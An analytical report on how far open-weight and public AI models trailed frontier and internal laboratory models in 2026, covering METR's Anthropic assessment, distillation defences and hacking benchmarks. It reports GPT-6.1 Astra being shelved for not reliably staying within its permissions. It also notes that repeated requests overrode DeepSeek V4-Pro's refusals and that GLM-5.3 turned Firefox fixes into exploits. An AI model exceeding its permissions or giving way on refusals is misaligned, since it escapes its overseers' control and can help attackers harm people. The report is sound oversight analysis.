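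That conclusion depends on the starting model. GPT-5.2 scored higher than Opus 4.5 on the same tests, and open models took six months to pass it. The trend is also based on only three eras. It measures the time to match the first model of each era, and by then closed developers have usually released something better.

| Source | Open models or period | Tests | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | January 2023 to October 2025 | ECI | 3 to 3.5 months |
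| Epoch AI | January to May 2026 | ECI | 4 months |
| Analysis of 17 benchmarks | 2026 | Public; private | 4 to 6 months; 8 to 10 months |
| yaroslavvb | GLM-5.2 | Artificial Analysis index | 3.4 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Overall; hacking | About 6 months; about 4 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4-Pro | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Cloutier and colleagues | Kimi K2.6; GLM-5.2 | Agent tasks | 4.8 months; 6 months |
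| Tom's Hardware, citing Mozilla | Data to September 2026 | Length of task | 4.4 months |
| Epoch AI | September 2026 | Furniture assembly | About 7 months |
| Barry | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro; Amazon Ergo | Earlier frontier scores | 93 days; 177 days |

### Why the estimates differ

Epoch AI's two figures for 2026 seem inconsistent. By the formula given earlier, a four-month lag at 15 ECI points a year should produce a gap of 5 points, but Epoch AI measured 8. The likely reason is that the rule for ties, which can count an open model as caught up while its score is still lower, shortens the lag, whereas the gap is calculated directly from the scores. When Epoch AI required the open model's score to be strictly higher, the average lag rose to six months, which the formula converts to 7.5 points. Six months is therefore the better figure for converting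 between months and points.

Different definitions of catching up also explain why two correct estimates of DeepSeek R1's lag differ. The analysis of 17 benchmarks counts each score separately, and R1 reached several of o1-preview's scores after 4.3 months. Cloutier and colleagues count an open model as caught up only when it matches the average across a set of benchmarks, which an updated R1 did after 8.5 months.

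The difference between public and private tests is more worrying, because it suggests that some scores are misleading. Questions published online may end up in a model's training data, so the model can learn the answers. A developer can also train on tasks that closely imitate a benchmark without copying it. Either practice raises the score more than the model's ability in other work. Closed developers do this too, but if open developers do it more, public tests will understate the lag. At 15 ECI points a year, an open model whose score was inflated by 5 points relative to its rivals would appear four months closer to the frontier than it was, which is about the difference between the public and private results.

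Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* suggests that Z.ai might put more effort into public benchmarks than OpenAI or Anthropic because its scores directly affect its share price. The post says this probably doesn't explain most of Z.ai's success. It also says that companies across the industry commonly buy training data for weak benchmarks, and that GLM-5.3 may have caught up by concentrating on fewer kinds of work.

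Private tests can instead overstate the lag. Evaluators often run Chinese models through third-party hosting companies to keep the questions secret, and a faulty setup there can lower the score. OpenAI also had access to some questions in FrontierMath, a private benchmark, which could have raised the closed models' scores. The true lag on such tests may therefore be somewhat less than eight to ten months. It could still be longer on ordinary work, because closed developers have more business customers and learn from how those customers use the models. Cloutier and colleagues found that Kimi K3 scored higher than Fable 5 on their own set of benchmarks, yet they preferred Fable for their daily work.

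All of these studies measure from the closed model's release, so they leave out closed models that are still unreleased.

### How open models catch up

Much of the improvement in open models comes from their developers' own work. Z.ai made GLM-5.3 from the same base model as GLM-5.2 and attributed the improvement to longer training on more varied tasks. Interconnects argues that nobody can distil the software needed to run such training at scale, and that American data companies now sell training tasks to Chinese laboratories.

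Ideas also spread through a cycle, described by Cloutier and colleagues, in which one laboratory makes an advance and others work out the method and build the same thing. Reasoning models are an example. By mid-2024, every major laboratory was publishing research on letting models use more computation on each answer, and DeepSeek released R1 four months after OpenAI released o1-preview.

Later developers can also reach a similar score with less computing. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 came out less than six months after GPT-5 and scored within 2 ECI points of it. Epoch AI estimates that training Kimi K2.5 took 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations, about a tenth of the 6.6 × 10²⁵ it estimates for GPT-5. The GPT-5 figure is speculative, and the saving could come from better methods, distillation, or both.

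Frontier developers sometimes release open-weight models themselves and decide how far behind those models will be. OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b on 5 August 2025, two days before GPT-5. The open-weight model scored 140.8 on the ECI, 9 points below GPT-5.

Release schedules also affect the measured lag. Interconnects guesses that Z.ai releases a model within days of finishing it, while OpenAI and Anthropic take months. If a closed model is released 114 days after it is finished and an open one is released immediately, a four-month lag between their releases means the open model was finished nearly eight months after the closed one. Cloutier and colleagues accept that closed developers delay releases, but point out that OpenAI held GPT-4 for 218 days in 2022 and 2023. Long delays are therefore not new and cannot explain why open models now catch up faster.

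### What Anthropic says about distillation

Distillation (training one model on another's answers) works better if the answers include their reasoning, because the new model can then learn the steps as well as the result.

Anthropic says that others illicitly distil Claude "at industrial scale", and that the resulting models can have Claude's capabilities without its safeguards. Help Net Security reports that Fable 5.2 has the company's strongest defences so far. One stops customers from editing Claude's earlier messages in a conversation to make it reveal its reasoning. According to Anthropic, the techniques used in Fable 5.2 cut the data that distillers collected by 90% to 99%.

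Anthropic is well placed to see unusual traffic on its own service, but outsiders cannot check this figure, and it presumably covers only the distillers Anthropic has identified. The two ends of the range also differ tenfold in what a distiller still gets. Someone who would have collected 10 million answers would get 1 million after a 90% cut and 100,000 after a 99% cut. Even 100,000 is nearly twice the 52,000 examples used to train Stanford's Alpaca, although copying a frontier model's skills at long tasks probably takes much more data than teaching a small model to follow instructions. The report of the announcement does not name any company, so the claim is hard to test or rebut.

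Interconnects accepts that Chinese laboratories could use distillation at scale, and mentions a recent paper showing simple ways to extract frontier models' reasoning. But it doesn't think distillation is the main reason these laboratories keep up, and it asks why American companies turned to the government for help before fixing the weakness. Anthropic has a commercial interest in attributing their progress to distillation, while the Interconnects writer, who follows open models, may be inclined to credit the developers.

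Fable 5.2 offers a partial test of how much distillation matters. If it matters a great deal and the new defences work, open models trained after November 2026 should take longer to catch up. Raschka's measurements came only 24 days after Fable 5.2's release, too soon to show an effect.

### Publishing the weights in stages

OpenAI published the weights of the smaller GPT-2 models before those of the larger ones. Some developers now offer a model through an interface first and publish its weights later.

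According to news.at's *Mistral Large 4*, the French company Mistral opened a preview of the model through its interface on 6 October 2026 and promised to publish the weights by the end of the month. The weights appeared on Hugging Face on 29 October, 23 days later. Until then, Mistral could have changed the model, blocked a user or cancelled the release.

The licence allows people to retrain the model and use it commercially, but anyone offering it to others as a service needs a separate agreement. Mistral can enforce that rule only through the law, since it no longer controls the files. Mistral says the model refuses 96.6% of malicious hacking requests, but that figure applies to the published version, before any retraining. The company acknowledges that the model could make real attacks easier. It also reserved a specialised variant for selected partners, including the security firm Orange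 Cyberdefense.

Z.ai similarly limited access to GLM-5.3 in August, citing the model's hacking ability. Selected security partners tested it in controlled settings, and Z.ai planned to publish the weights two weeks after the announcement. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this temporary limit with the lasting ones at OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to register before using their strongest hacking models. By October, Epoch AI ranked GLM-5.3 as the best open-weight model for hacking.

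Two or three weeks is enough time to find serious faults in a model and perhaps to cancel the release, but like the 13-day preview of GPT-5.6, it is too short to give defenders much of a head start.

### What a developer cannot undo

A developer that publishes a model's weights can no longer monitor or ban its users. Refusal training, which teaches a model to turn down harmful requests, remains in the weights, but UK AISI says that people with the weights can often reverse it easily. When DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused the institute's hacking tasks, repeating the request was enough to make it comply. CAISI found that GLM-5.2's safeguards allowed the model to help develop exploits and blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than those of the American models CAISI compared it with.

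A developer that discovers a dangerous ability after publishing a model's weights can release a safer version, but it cannot make anyone switch. This permanence also attracts users, who can build on a model that no company can alter or withdraw. Open weights also let users keep their data on their own machines and let safety researchers study the model's inner workings.

Few people can run the best open models themselves. Kimi K3 is about 1.56 terabytes, and Mozilla lists a setup with at least 64 specialised chips for running it. By Mozilla's figures, the best open model that fits on one server scores 10 points below the top model, and the best that fits on one chip scores 23 points below. Most users rent an open model from a hosting company, which can set its own rules, but a government or a well-funded criminal group could buy the hardware. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small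 enough to run on consumer graphics cards matched the frontier within a year or less.

Mozilla's developers publish the code for a Firefox security fix before the updated browser reaches users. In an experiment that Epoch AI published on 29 October, the open-weight model GLM-5.3 turned such fixes into working attacks on six Firefox releases. Each attack cost about $1,000 and needed only one click from the victim. Z.ai cannot withdraw the model, so Mozilla's best defence is to shorten the time between publishing a fix and delivering it.

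Defenders use open models too. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke in. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, says that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. A critic in the same article calls that overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics within a week, faster than a hospital can. The White House's voluntary review framework reportedly does not cover open models, so a developer can publish one without even that review.

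## Evidence on models kept inside the laboratories

Estimates of how far open models trail closed ones leave out the time a company uses a closed model internally before releasing it. Outsiders rarely learn how long that period lasted until later. California's SB 53 does not require companies to announce their internal models, so most known dates of internal use come from audits, leaks, researchers with contacts inside the companies, or the companies themselves.

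### The delays before GPT-4 and o1

Buck writes in *How useful is the information you get*, a post on Redwood Research's blog, that OpenAI finished pretraining GPT-4 about seven months before releasing it. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. This is consistent with Cloutier and colleagues, who report that OpenAI held the model for 218 days before release. Given the release on 14 March 2023, pretraining would have ended in early August 2022. Bing's preview users got an early version about six months later, before Microsoft confirmed that it was GPT-4.

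OpenAI's staff did not have the finished GPT-4 for all of that time. A model fresh from pretraining can continue a text but follows instructions poorly, so OpenAI still had to train it further and test it. Insiders still knew for months roughly how capable it would be. Buck says it would have been nice to know that GPT-4 was more intelligent than one might have expected.

Buck also writes that OpenAI kept o1, its first reasoning model, secret for 10 months. He counts from November 2023, by which time a project called Q* existed, to September 2024, when OpenAI released o1. Any version that existed in November was probably weaker than the released one, so the lag for equal capability was probably shorter than 10 months. But OpenAI's staff learned early that training a model to reason at length before answering worked well, and a competitor could have used that knowledge long before o1 was ready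 to sell.

### Whether competition has shortened the delays

Buck argues that competition has made such long delays rare. He thinks companies now release most models soon after training and evaluating them. The lead OpenAI had after launching ChatGPT has shrunk considerably, and he doubts the company could still hold back a leading model for seven months.

Overall, he guesses that working at a frontier company is about as useful as seeing 2.5 months into the future. This estimate includes the information an insider gets but excludes the benefit of using the newest models. It also applies to someone who already talks to company staff all the time, so most people would gain more.

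The delays known from 2026 are shorter than the earlier ones, but the starting points differ.

| Model | Count starts | Count ends | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | End of pretraining, August 2022 | Public release, March 2023 | About 7 months |
| o1 | Project exists, by November 2023 | Public release, September 2024 | About 10 months |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Internal use, about early March 2026 | Release of the comparable Fable 5, 9 June 2026 | About 3 months |
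| Anthropic's "Model 2" | End of training, July 2026 | Still unreleased on 5 November 2026 | More than 3 months |

The start date for Mythos Preview comes from Buck, who notes that Anthropic published evaluation results a month after deploying the model internally. A chart in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* marks internal access as a separate milestone from the model's release. The public got Fable 5 about three months after internal use began, but the export-control shutdown delayed lasting access until nearly four months after that start.

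These figures only partly support Buck. GPT-4's seven months included further training after pretraining, whereas Mythos Preview was already in use when its three months began. If OpenAI spent half of the seven months on further training, the remaining delay was about as long as Mythos Preview's.

The table also includes only models that outsiders have heard of. If a company finished a model in spring 2026 and never mentioned it, the table could be missing the longest delay of the year.

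### Inside access at four companies

Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw chain of thought, for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). The assessment covered 16 February to 16 March. METR designed it to be repeated at intervals rather than at product launches, which makes it better suited to models that a company may never release.

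The executive summary does not give the size of the gap between these models and public ones. METR tried to avoid inviting comparisons between the companies' capabilities and let them redact or anonymise non-public information. Any company could also leave the pilot silently before approving the use of its information, so companies other than the four named participants may have started it.

METR published the report on 19 May, nine weeks after the assessment period ended, and the companies announced new models in that time. The internal models from March could therefore have been far ahead of the models publicly documented in March, even if they were no better than those publicly documented by 19 May.

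According to Buck, Anthropic was using Mythos Preview internally before 16 March. The public first heard of the model from Fortune on 26 March, and Anthropic published its evaluation results on 7 April. In a comparison made on 19 May, Mythos Preview would count as a documented model, although the public did not know about it when the assessment period ended.

The public also cannot always use a model that a company has documented. On 19 May, anyone could read about Mythos Preview, but only about 50 organisations had approved access, and Fable 5 would not be released for another three weeks. Comparing internal models with documented ones shows how much of the frontier the public could know about. METR would have to compare the internal models with generally available ones to learn how much of it people could use.

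### Anthropic's unreleased models

METR later spent much longer at Anthropic, where its staff worked for just over 11 weeks, from 12 August to 29 October 2026. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, examines how much AI is speeding up the company's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the effort at about two and a half full-time people and reports that METR took no payment, although Anthropic supplied free tokens for the work.

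This time, METR did not test the models itself. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models. It worked from about 15 interviews and Anthropic's records, including benchmark scores, training data and measures of how staff used AI. In a few cases, Anthropic withheld information it considered too sensitive.

The Indian Express article *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* gives the code names of three unreleased models. Model 2 finished training in July, Model 3 in August or September, and Model 4 in September or October. METR's data also include an unreleased Anthropic model from 2022, labelled "Unreleased 2022".

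In informal Slack polls in October, Anthropic employees estimated that the company's most capable internal model made them about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. That was double what they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5, which some outsiders also had. METR considered the polls very weak evidence because employees put little effort into their answers, voting with emoji reactions. A person can also write code much faster and still have to wait for a training run. The polls suggest that employees found the newer model more useful than Mythos 5, but the size of the difference is unreliable.

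It is unclear whether Anthropic has since released any of the three models. The most likely match is the model behind Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which came out on 9 November, four days after METR's report. Selected partners had reportedly been using Fable 5.2 for some time before its release, so it probably existed while METR was still working at Anthropic.

If that model was Model 4, Anthropic released it within 10 weeks of finishing its training, which would support Buck's argument about competition. If it was Model 2, Anthropic waited more than three months. Anthropic could also have made version 5.2 by further training one of the three models, or by training a separate model that METR's code names do not cover.

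### Progress at about twice the earlier rate

METR measured progress with AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. It compared how fast the scores of Anthropic's models rose before and after October 2025:

acceleration = points gained per year since October 2025 ÷ points gained per year before

METR's main estimate is that Anthropic is progressing at 1.9 times its earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. At that pace, Anthropic makes as much progress in a year as it used to make in about 23 months, with an interval of 18 to 34 months.

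Anthropic gave a figure of 1.7 in its system card for Claude Haiku 5.5. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR's figure was higher because it included newer, unreleased models.

Mowshowitz (thezvi) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that with public models alone, someone could argue that Mythos was a single jump and that progress then continued at the old rate. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better successors.) A jump and a lasting change in rate look the same until there are later models to compare. The newer internal models' scores made a lasting change more plausible, but people outside the company did not have them until METR published its report.

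The estimates vary considerably with the method:

| Estimate | Acceleration |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's system card for Opus 5.5 | At least 1.5 |
| Anthropic's system card for Haiku 5.5 | 1.7 |
| METR's main estimate from AECI | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| METR, with other analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| METR, including models from all developers | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

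Brinsa points out that the 95% interval covers only uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of models or the assumption about how benchmark task difficulty is distributed. Changing that assumption gave the range from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR found most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

The result also depends on how fast Anthropic was improving before October 2025. If scores rose by 10 points a year before then and by 19 afterwards, the acceleration would be 1.9-fold, but if the true earlier rate was 13 points, it would be only about 1.5-fold. METR acknowledges that Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its progress or that its growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. The lower acceleration for all developers is consistent with the earlier scores being too low, but METR also suggests that Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks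 than those of other companies.

Even if AECI is calculated correctly, it covers only well-specified tasks that software or a language model can grade. In *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, Chan and Huamani report METR's warning that the acceleration might not extend to "messy" tasks that are harder to define. Research depends on one such task, choosing which experiment to run next.

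Anthropic's benchmarks are also increasingly saturated, meaning models score so close to the maximum that the tests can barely distinguish between them. Two weeks later, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) evaluated public models in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* and concluded that their capabilities were also getting harder to measure.

If METR's main estimate is right, Anthropic would have to nearly halve its delays to keep the capability gap from growing. Competition may therefore have shortened delays without narrowing the gap.

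METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up, mainly by assisting human researchers. It also thinks other causes probably played a large role in late 2025. One researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor.

Buck expects companies to become more secretive if one of them pulls well ahead by using AI in its research. The leader could then keep its best model for internal work without losing many customers to rivals. Anthropic's research seems to be speeding up, but the company still had close competitors in November, when it compared Fable 5.2 with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

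The findings surprised some people who follow the field closely. According to thezvi, METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. Inside information on this subject may have been worth more than the 2.5 months Buck estimated.

### What Anthropic removed from the assessment

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information in it. METR could publish its highest-level conclusions, disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and say whether its findings relied on the redacted material. Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, including key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of possible bottlenecks and forecasts.

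Anthropic told METR that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. But he argued that publishing exactly what was driving the speed-up would reveal commercially sensitive information and show others how to go faster, which would worsen the risks METR was studying.

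McCandlish's argument for keeping training methods secret is reasonable, but it is less persuasive for information that would show how far ahead an internal model is without revealing how Anthropic built it. Outsiders cannot tell how much of the redacted material was of that kind. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public that month, so it had a financial reason to protect its methods and perhaps to welcome a finding of rapid progress.

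The hidden evidence may not make the case stronger. Mowshowitz thinks METR is implying that it does, but METR also wrote that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to combine it. METR concluded that the public had to rely on METR's judgement much more than would be ideal.

METR's independence also had limits. It noted that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. One member of its team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed that member's work. Midway through the project, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided computing power between capabilities and safety.

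The assessment was separate from the October agreement that gave six METR employees the same access as an Anthropic employee. The terms CNA reported allow only limited redactions, so they would probably let METR publish more of its evidence about unreleased models. Anthropic could still try to classify some of that evidence as model architecture.

An earlier document shows how a public version can leave out useful detail without being false. In its public Risk Report of August 2026, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of two. Brinsa reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but called an overall speed-up above 2 plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version and suggested that "roughly two" would have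 been more informative.

That difference could affect how people judge the company's safety thresholds. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low catastrophic risk, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

### Research results from unreleased models

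Companies sometimes publish an internal model's output before outsiders can use the model. On 6 October, in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts written by an unreleased model. Many came with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step of a proof. The Next Web reported that OpenAI's September claim about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, was based on work by the same model.

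A formal proof is unusually good evidence about an unreleased model because mathematicians can check it without trusting the company or using the model. They still have to confirm that the formal statement matches the theorem in the manuscript. OpenAI acknowledged that the results without formal proofs could contain errors.

A correct proof shows that the model produced it at least once, but not how often the model fails. For example, 722 successful papers from OpenAI's model would mean a success rate of about 72% if it attempted 1,000 problems, but less than 1% if it attempted 100,000. The published papers would look the same in both cases. To interpret them, outsiders would need to know how many problems the company tried, how it chose them, and how much people helped the model.

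The amount of computing used also affects results. Peter Wildeford, quoted by thezvi, says AI companies run their models with something like 10,000 times more computing than ordinary users have. This is a casual estimate, but the general point is sound. An impressive result can come from a better model, from many more attempts by a model much like the public one, or from both. Someone could test these explanations by giving a public model the same problems and the same computing budget. The model would need to have finished training before 6 October, since a later one could have learned from the published proofs.

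Mathematics is also a favourable subject for such announcements because many mathematical problems, like the tasks in AECI, have answers that are easy to check. A company can therefore train on them at scale and discard failed attempts. A model that is far ahead of public models in mathematics may have a much smaller lead in work that requires judgement.

Such announcements can still show that a capability existed by a certain date. OpenAI had the mathematics model by September and had not released it by 6 October. Before 9 November, Anthropic had a model that could help Physical Superintelligence produce its proof. Neither case shows how long the model had existed or whether the company had a better one.

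### GPT-6.1 Astra

The public learned about GPT-6.1 Astra on 28 September, when Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI was shelving the model's planned October release. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its permissions.

A filter like the one on Fable 5 can block a user's dangerous request, but it may not help when the model does more than a harmless request asked for. This can also happen when a company's own staff use the model, and they may give it access to more sensitive systems than customers would. Shelving a release protects the public from one source of risk but does not by itself stop internal use.

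OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, two and a half to seven weeks after the planned release of 6.1, depending on the intended date in October. It is unclear whether 6.2 was a corrected version of the shelved model or a separate one. If 6.2 was at least as capable as 6.1, shelving 6.1 delayed public access to that level of capability by several weeks, although 6.1 itself may never be released.

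Press reports on GPT-6.1 Astra revealed that the model existed and why OpenAI held it back, but gave no score that outsiders could compare with the public version's. The mathematics manuscripts showed some of an unreleased model's best work but little about its failures. OpenAI chose to publish the manuscripts, while the news about GPT-6.1 Astra came out through the press. Neither set of disclosures is a representative sample of the models that companies keep internal.

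## How much of the frontier the public could use on three dates in 2026

On 20 April 2026, the best AI model now known to have existed scored about 3 points higher on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) than the best one the public could use. On 20 June, the difference was less than 1 point, too small to distinguish from measurement error. By 17 November, the public had Claude Fable 5.2, which had the highest published ECI score, but companies' internal models had no public scores. These scores measure general ability, and the public was further behind in fields that developers block, such as hacking.

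On the first date, Anthropic was restricting access to Claude Mythos Preview, and OpenAI was three days from releasing GPT-5.5. On the second, a US government order had taken Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline, and OpenAI had not begun its preview of GPT-5.6. On the third, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra.

### The best models on each date

The table lists the best model at each level of access. Models that only evaluators could use outside the company count as laboratory models.

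| Date | Who could use it | Best model | ECI | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 April | Anyone, as open weights | Kimi K2.6 | 151.00 | 149.37 to 152.57 |
| 20 April | Any customer | GPT-5.4 Pro | 158.55 | 156.10 to 161.24 |
| 20 April | Chosen customers | Claude Mythos Preview | | |
| 20 April | Laboratory and testers | GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.71 | 158.95 to 164.88 |
| 20 June | Anyone, as open weights | GLM-5.2 | 152.02 | 150.20 to 154.01 |
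| 20 June | Any customer | GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.71 | 158.95 to 164.88 |
| 20 June | Chosen customers | Unclear | | |
| 20 June | Laboratory and testers | Claude Fable 5, withdrawn | 162.48 | 159.33 to 165.76 |
| 17 November | Anyone, as open weights | Kimi K3, or a newer model with no score | 157.33 | 154.74 to 159.70 |
| 17 November | Any customer | Claude Fable 5.2 | 174, from a later edition | |
| 17 November | Chosen customers | Claude Mythos 5.2 | | |
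| 17 November | Laboratory and testers | Unclear | | |

All the scores except Fable 5.2's come from the data Epoch AI used on 1 September. Epoch AI recalculates every score when it adds models or tests, so these scores differ slightly from the May scores used earlier for open-weight models.

The laboratory rows rely on hindsight. Few outsiders knew on 20 April how good GPT-5.5 Pro was, although Epoch AI lists test runs on a pre-release version. Fable 5 is in the June laboratory row because Anthropic had switched it off for every customer.

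Most of the empty cells are for models that outsiders could not test freely. Epoch AI gives a general score only to models with results from at least four benchmarks. In June, OpenAI's partners were testing GPT-5.5-Cyber, which has no general score. It is unclear whether Anthropic's partners could still use Mythos Preview then. The November laboratory row could include OpenAI's unreleased mathematics model and one or more of Anthropic's Models 2 to 4. METR reviewed four companies' internal models early in the year but gave no scores on a shared scale.

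### From points to months

The best models have gained about 14 ECI points a year since September 2024, so dividing a gap by that rate gives its size in months of average progress. On 20 April, the gap between open-weight and generally available models was:

(158.55 − 151.00) ÷ 14 × 12 = 6.5 months

Both scores are uncertain. If their errors are independent, the combined error is the square root of the sum of the squared errors. The low end of the gap is then 7.55 − √(2.45² + 1.57²), or 4.6 points, and the high end is 10.7. The next table applies the same method to the other gaps.

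| Date | Gap | ECI points | Months of progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 April | Open-weight to public | 7.6 (4.6 to 10.7) | 6.5 (4.0 to 9.2) |
| 20 April | Public to laboratory | 3.2 (−0.7 to 7.2) | 2.7 (−0.6 to 6.1) |
| 20 June | Open-weight to public | 9.7 (6.3 to 13.3) | 8.3 (5.4 to 11.4) |
| 20 June | Public to laboratory | 0.8 (−3.7 to 5.1) | 0.7 (−3.2 to 4.3) |
| 17 November | Open-weight to public | About 17 | About 14 |

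Open-weight models were clearly behind on all three dates. The two gaps between public and laboratory models could be zero, but they could also be larger than they appear, because a company may have had a better model that nobody outside it has heard of.

The gaps measure months of progress, not how long the public waited. On 20 April, GPT-5.5 Pro was 2.7 months of progress ahead of the best public model, but the public got it three days later. The gaps for open models are also smaller when counted back to the first closed model that matched each one, at five months for Kimi K2.6 on 20 April and seven for GLM-5.2 on 20 June.

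Mythos Preview has no official score, but Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, cites an outside estimate of about 161. That would put it 2.5 points, or about two months, ahead of GPT-5.4 Pro. The estimate converts scores from Anthropic's own version of the index, and Todd had heard that it was slightly too high because Anthropic had fixed the wrong version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130. Epoch AI gives 134.29 to the version Anthropic used. If Anthropic's scale otherwise matches Epoch AI's at GPT-5 (150), and nobody corrected the error, the 11 points above GPT-5 shrink to:

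11 × (150 − 134.29) ÷ (150 − 130) = 8.6

Mythos Preview would then score 158.6, level with GPT-5.4 Pro. Its general lead over public models on 20 April was therefore probably somewhere between nothing and two months. GPT-5.5 Pro removed any such lead on 23 April, 16 days after Anthropic announced the preview. (The 63-day wait described earlier was for a comparable model from Anthropic itself.)

The November figure is much rougher. The score of 174 comes from Globaia, a site that charts Epoch AI's scores. Globaia notes that recalculation can move earlier scores by a few points. It lists GPT-4 at 122, while Epoch AI's September data list the March 2023 version at 126 and the June one at 122. Subtracting a September score from a November one may therefore add an error of several points.

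Fable 5.2 was also unusually far ahead of the trend. Extending Epoch AI's trend line to 9 November gives a score of about 168, with a 90% prediction interval that ends just below 174. Fable 5.2 was 6 points above the line, which adds about five months to the gap. The lag is shorter if it is measured from the date a closed model first matched Kimi K3. GPT-5.4 Pro did so on 5 March, 257 days (a little over eight months) before 17 November. A newer open model could shorten the lag further, but Raschka's figure of 93 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro dates from 3 December, and it is unclear whether that model was out by 17 November.

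### Why there is no percentage

ECI scores cannot give the percentage of the frontier that the public could use, because the scale has no maximum and no meaningful zero. Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150 to put the numbers in a convenient range.

Dividing Kimi K2.6's score by GPT-5.4 Pro's gives 95%, but that percentage would change if Epoch AI had chosen different fixed points for its scale, even with the same models and test results. If it had chosen 30 and 50, every score would be 100 points lower, and the same division would give 87%. With 0 and 20, it would give 74%.

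The gap is 7.55 points on all three versions. Stretching the scale would change the gap and the yearly rate of progress by the same factor, so the gap in months would stay at 6.5. Months are therefore a better unit here than percentages.

Some measures of ability do have a natural zero, such as the length of task a model can complete. When Epoch AI launched the index, a gain of 5 points roughly matched a doubling of METR's task length. If that still held in April, GPT-5.4 Pro could complete tasks about 2.8 times as long as Kimi K2.6 could (2^(7.55 ÷ 5)). But calculating a percentage of the whole frontier would also require a score for the best model in existence, which outsiders may not know about.

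### How long the public waited for equal hacking ability

Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview because of its hacking ability. UK AISI measures this ability with a 32-step simulated attack on a company network, in which Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the attack, in 3 of 10 attempts, and that GPT-5.5 then finished it in 2 of 10.

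Ten attempts are too few to tell those results apart. Two successes in 10 are compatible with a true success rate from about 3% to 56%, and three with a rate from about 7% to 65%. GPT-5.5 did better than Mythos on a set of shorter exercises in finding and exploiting flaws. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that the simulated network had no active defences, so neither model's result shows that it could break into a well-defended company.

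Willison (2026) pointed out on the day of the results that anyone could already use GPT-5.5. On this test, the restriction kept an equal capability from the public for 16 days, from 7 to 23 April. The delay was 28 days if counted from 26 March, when Anthropic confirmed that some customers had early access. Anthropic had expected other companies to take 6 to 18 months to release a model with similar hacking ability.

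The 16 days should be treated as a minimum, because it is unclear whether the GPT-5.5 that UK AISI tested had the public version's safeguards. If it had none, the test shows what the model could do, but an ordinary customer would have had to get past the safeguards to do the same. The public would then have waited longer for a usable equivalent, perhaps much longer.

Mythos Preview also improved. The UK AI Security Institute later received a newer checkpoint, which was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated attacks. GPT-5.5 had matched the early April version, but partners may have been using a better one by May.

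Other hacking tests show a larger lead. Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of which measure how well a model builds exploits, into a cyber version of the ECI. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, and GPT-5.5 was two to three months ahead. A summary by jc-aiwiki gives 90% intervals of 3 to 13 months for Mythos Preview and 1 to 5 months for GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 came out half a month later, so Mythos Preview's lead over it was about four months (7 − 2.5 − 0.5). The intervals overlap, so the true lead could be much smaller.

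At the trend's pace, public models would have reached Mythos Preview's level on these benchmarks in early November, within the range Anthropic predicted. The restriction may therefore have withheld several months of progress in writing exploits, but very little ability to carry out a long attack on an undefended network.

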